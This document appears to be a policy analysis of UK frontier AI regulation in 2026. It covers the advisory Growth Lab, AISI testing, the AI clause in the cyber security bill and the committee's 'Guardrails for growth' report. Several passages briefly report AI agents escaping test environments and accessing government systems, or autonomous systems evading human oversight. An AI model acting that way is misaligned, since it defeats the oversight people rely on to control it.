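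As of December 2026, the government does not appear to have introduced the bill, so the exact terms and limits of the power remain open. In September Healey promised sandbox powers that would be "ready to deploy next year", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). The same announcement told ministers that public consultations are not always required. If ministers skipped consultation on sandboxes, outsiders would lose one of their main chances to influence secondary legislation before it reached Parliament.

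### The advisory lab for legal services

The advisory lab, which the government launched on 8 June 2026, has none of these powers. The Ministry of Justice told applicants that it "cannot change legislation or create exemptions from the law", Legal Futures reported in *Legal Services AI Growth Lab opens doors for applications*. The ministry planned to choose around a dozen ideas for a process lasting about nine months.

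Four regulators take part. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) supervises solicitors, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers supervises specialist property lawyers, and the Legal Services Board oversees both bodies. The fourth is the ICO. According to the SRA's *Applications open for government's Advisory AI Growth Lab in legal services*, law firms, AI developers, public bodies and businesses outside legal regulation could all apply.

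A law firm might want an AI system to draft letters from its clients' files, for example, but be unsure whether sending those files to a software company would breach client confidentiality or data protection law. The SRA and the ICO could work through the question together with the firm, which could save it a lot of time. Regulatory advice also has plenty of room to improve. The UK government reported that in 2024 only 41% of businesses trusted it and 36% could easily find guidance, both down from 2022.

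DSIT told applicants that they would receive no funding, no safe harbour and no letters of comfort (written reassurance from a regulator). A firm could therefore take part in good faith and still face enforcement later. A company that wanted its software to run court cases alone would need a change in the law, because the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves some work, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people.

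This also means that one of the main economic arguments for the Growth Lab does not apply to the existing version, which is advisory and lifts no legal barriers. In 2025, DSIT suggested that AI in areas such as legal services and planning could bring billions of pounds in economic value by 2035. That estimate came from DSIT's own internal analysis and assumed that the lab would lift unnecessary legal barriers.

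The Lab could still lead to rule changes by a slower route. The regulators will use it to look for unintended barriers in their own rules, many of which they can change without an Act of Parliament. Solicitor News' *SRA, LSB and CLC join government AI growth lab* quotes the Legal Services Board as saying that, after testing, it and the regulators it oversees will consider what changes, "if any", to make.

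Applications closed on 27 September. Under DSIT's timetable, the government was to choose participants by 30 October, work was to start on 2 November and the scheme was to close on 30 July 2027. The government does not appear to have published a list of participants. *Does the AI Growth Lab mark a turning point for responsible AI* (2026), an article by the software company OneAdvanced published in Legal Futures in late November, still described the lab's work in the future tense and named no participants.

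It is also unclear which department is in charge. The Ministry of Justice invited the applications, while Bristol Law Society's *The Advisory AI Growth Lab* named DSIT as host of the 10 August launch webinar. The government has since abolished DSIT without making clear which department took over the lab. The SRA expects further sectors to follow legal services.

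## July 2024 to December 2026: the postponed frontier AI law and the AI Security Institute

In its June 2024 manifesto, more than a year before it proposed the Growth Lab, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of 17 July was more cautious. It said the new government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and none of the roughly 40 bills it listed was about AI.

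The leading developers had agreed voluntarily to let governments test their models before release. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said this frontier AI bill would make those agreements legally binding and give the government's own testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), more independence from ministers. The plan was modest, since it mostly required a few companies to do what they had already agreed to do.

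Ministers then delayed the bill twice in 2025. In February the Guardian reported that they had meant to publish it before Christmas but had put it off until at least the summer, because they wanted to stay close to Donald Trump's new administration and worried that a law would make the UK less attractive to AI companies. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted to expand the fairly narrow safety bill to cover copyright, a bitterly disputed issue in AI policy.

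The larger bill has not appeared either. The King's Speech in May 2026 included the Regulating for Growth Bill, which contains a power to relax rules, but no frontier AI bill. The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that Keir Starmer's government had still been working on compulsory testing before release, but the work lapsed as his government ended.

### AI policy after DSIT

Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, abolished DSIT and split up its work. Science and innovation joined business and trade in a single department under Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary. The culture department has "digital" in its name again. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government, and now sits in the Cabinet.

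DSIT had been responsible both for promoting AI companies and for testing their models. Separating the two has some merit, because a minister who has to attract AI investment has a reason to avoid rules that AI companies dislike. But it is now harder to tell who decides AI policy, because Narayan speaks for the government on AI while Reynolds has made its fullest public case against a frontier AI law.

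Narayan has sounded both open to a law and sceptical of one. In a letter to a Commons committee on 23 September 2026, Narayan (2026) said the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he said at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model in the UK.

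This is a poor argument. Breese quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, as saying that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not forbid it to train. The government is also putting a lot of money and effort into getting more data centres built. Above all, a ban on training in the UK would not affect models that companies train elsewhere and British people use. When Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it had to drop its training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

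### What the AI Security Institute does

Rishi Sunak's government launched AISI in November 2023, around the time of its international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce started that spring. Its researchers test what the most capable models can do. For example, they may ask a model to break into a simulated computer network and record how far it gets, or try to trick it into helping with a biological weapon despite its safeguards. They also study whether people could lose control of such systems.

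*UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI tools beat the institute's hardest hacking test in only five hours. If the developer learns of such a result before release, it can strengthen its safeguards, and the government can warn hospitals and banks. A model's failure is harder to interpret, because a model that fails to break into a network in one test might succeed with more time or better instructions.

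AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until Kyle renamed it in February 2025. He said it would concentrate on security risks, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government had previously used "AI safety" to mean preventing and reducing both accidental and deliberate harms from AI, as Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. The narrower remit makes sense for a small body with rare skills. But it means that if a hospital's triage tool ranked a patient too low because of her ethnicity, she would have to turn to the ordinary regulators, under the approach chosen in 2023.

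AISI is not a regulator and cannot demand to see a model, fine a company or stop a release. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model that AISI had not tested, and no law required the company to wait. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Testing after release is still useful, but by then anyone who wants to misuse the model may already have it. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan told developers "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he had no power to enforce this.

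HM Treasury announced that the October package gave AISI an extra £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The money should pay for better tests, but it does not give AISI the right to see any model.

AISI's lack of powers is an advantage because companies may tell a body that cannot punish them about problems they would hide from an inspector. This is a good reason to keep AISI separate from any future regulator, but a much weaker reason not to have a regulator.

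### The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers had no frontier AI bill, but they had a cyber security bill before Parliament. On 12 October the Cabinet Office said the government would explore using it to protect essential services from AI risks, including autonomous systems that escape human oversight. A week later the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government understand AI cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation would set out the details after consultation with industry.

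The bill extends existing cyber security rules to more of the companies that others depend on, such as data centre operators. After a serious incident, a company would have to notify the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller report within 72 hours and then tell affected customers (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). Companies would have to report some incidents even if they had not yet disrupted a service.

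In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the clause goes much further than ministers suggested. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as one of its critical suppliers, wherever the developer was based. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models, and impose sanctions if it refused. Smith also complains that the government added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament very little time to examine it.

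If Smith is right, the UK would gain some power over frontier developers without passing a frontier AI bill. But that power would come from a cyber security law and would depend on an essential service using the model. A model that helped somebody design a dangerous virus might fall outside it, even if it posed a greater risk than the one the energy company used. How much ministers could require would also depend heavily on the secondary legislation.

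The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones wanted a more direct approach. The UK Parliament's list of Lords amendments refers to a new clause on "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for AISI, which would have made it something like a regulator.

The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December. Governments usually get their own amendments through, so some version of the AI clause will probably stay in the bill.

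### "Guardrails for growth"

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for much more in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Liam Byrne, a former Labour minister, chairs the committee, and seven of its eleven members are Labour MPs, so the criticism came largely from the government's own side. The committee had begun taking evidence on 13 October, as it announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It heard first from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, then from four leading developers, and finally from AISI and government officials.

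The committee found ten gaps in the UK's framework. The government has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. AISI has no legal right of access to models, and no independent party has to verify companies' safety claims. Companies face too few controls on how they train, contain and use models internally before release. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release or report incidents after one. The government lacks the power to restrict or halt a deployment. There are too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Victims have inadequate means of redress, and whistleblowers have too little protection.

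To close these gaps, the committee recommended targeted legislation for known risks and a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. It also wanted a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models to cause harm, and an international convention. It thought all five might be necessary, and asked the government for a strategy explaining how old and new laws would fit together.

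A duty to prevent harm could make a big difference to someone injured by an AI system if it let them hold the developer responsible. Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers were too free to pass liability on to the organisations that used their systems. A hospital, for example, can check how a triage tool performs on its own patients, but it has very little control over how another company trained the underlying model.

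In *Guardrails for growth*, the committee argued that AI will make the country richer only if businesses and public services use it widely, which they will not do unless they trust it. It said that trust had been damaged by recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. The committee cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, and calculated that the top of this range would be worth up to £38 billion a year. The bottom would be worth about £12 billion.

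Those figures measure what AI might add to the economy, not what safety rules would add. The rules would help growth only if distrust is holding back a lot of useful AI and the rules would reduce that distrust. Both conditions seem plausible for a hospital, which has to answer for its mistakes, but less so for an office worker who uses a chatbot to tidy up an email. Rules also have drawbacks, and a slow approval process could delay the products that the committee wants people to use. Even so, ministers have made the same argument about trust, so they can't easily object to it in principle. The committee also thought that the UK could sell its expertise in testing AI to other countries, which is a more direct way for safety to produce growth.

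### Would a UK law cost access to frontier models?

Reynolds set out the opposing case on the BBC on 6 December. He said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). That is true, but the committee had not said it was easy. His more serious argument was that other countries build the frontier models and Britain could lose access to them if it passed its own law, so countries needed to act together.

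Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* that Reynolds said the most advanced models come first from the United States and then, after a delay, from China. This is mostly right, and the committee agreed that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, even though its parent company is American. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, Constantin reports. Britain already regulates many products it does not make. Its medicines regulator, for example, decides whether an American scanner is safe enough for a British hospital.

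Byrne's reply works well for some of the gaps the committee identified. Parliament could require a company to provide evidence of safety before selling a model in the UK, report incidents there, and stop selling the model if it proved dangerous. But a UK law would do little about an AI agent that escaped from a test in a California laboratory, which could attack a British computer before its developer had sold anything in Britain. It would also do little about a Chinese open-weight model that a criminal can download for free. Reynolds is therefore right that these risks need international agreement.

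The claim about access is harder to judge. Losing access to the best models would certainly harm the UK. Two government pilots with frontier AI have helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in public computer systems. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The UK had no frontier AI law, so something else must have caused its delays. The EU has a law that imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and its figure was only four percentage points higher.

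This is some evidence that regulation delays a few models, but little evidence that it cuts off a country's access to models. It isn't conclusive, because the EU is a much larger market than the UK and companies may accept more regulation to stay in it. The few models that companies held back could also have been the important ones.

OpenAI's call for UK legislation also weakens Reynolds's argument, because a company that asks for a law is unlikely to leave the country when it gets one. It might still leave if the law were much tougher than it had in mind, and other developers might act differently. The risk therefore depends on what the law would require. A duty to report serious incidents should be a very small burden for a large developer. Compulsory independent testing might delay a launch for weeks, and Reynolds specifically rejected compulsory testing.

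Constantin, citing the Guardian, reports that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if the government creates a new regulator. This may be the strongest form of the worry, because developers give that access voluntarily and could stop at any time. But it is also an uncomfortable reason for having no law, because if companies can threaten to withdraw access whenever Parliament considers regulating them, they have considerable influence over what Parliament does. A legal right of access would reduce that influence, at least for models that companies want to sell in the UK.

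Reynolds concluded that no country could pass such a law alone. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he pointed instead to Britain's reliance on regulators in each sector. General-purpose models have been the weak point of that system since 2023. His position is also somewhat at odds with the rest of the government's. Narayan had said in October that "we will legislate wherever necessary", and the clause in the cyber bill may already give ministers some power over foreign developers.

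### The 2027 G20 presidency

The government's alternative is an international agreement. The UK will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham told the Labour conference that he would use it to put AI "centre stage" and then develop a "new global code". The Commons committee wants a convention on AI safety and security that year, and has asked for evidence on how the UK could secure one. A convention would normally bind the countries that ratified it, whereas a code might be voluntary.

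Burnham went further on 30 November, when he gave evidence to senior MPs. According to Byrne's transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he quoted a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. In it, AISI warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models", and that nobody knew whether AI might eventually build better AI without human involvement. Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

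The G20 is a sensible place to try this because both the United States and China belong to it, but it works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements. Most governments could happily sign a statement that humans should stay in control, but it would be much harder to get them to let outsiders check what happens inside their companies' laboratories, where AI is now helping to build its successors.

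A treaty does not change British law by itself, so if one required developers to submit their models for testing, Parliament would probably have to pass an Act to make them do it. The government could draft that Act now and bring it into force once enough other countries had agreed to do the same.
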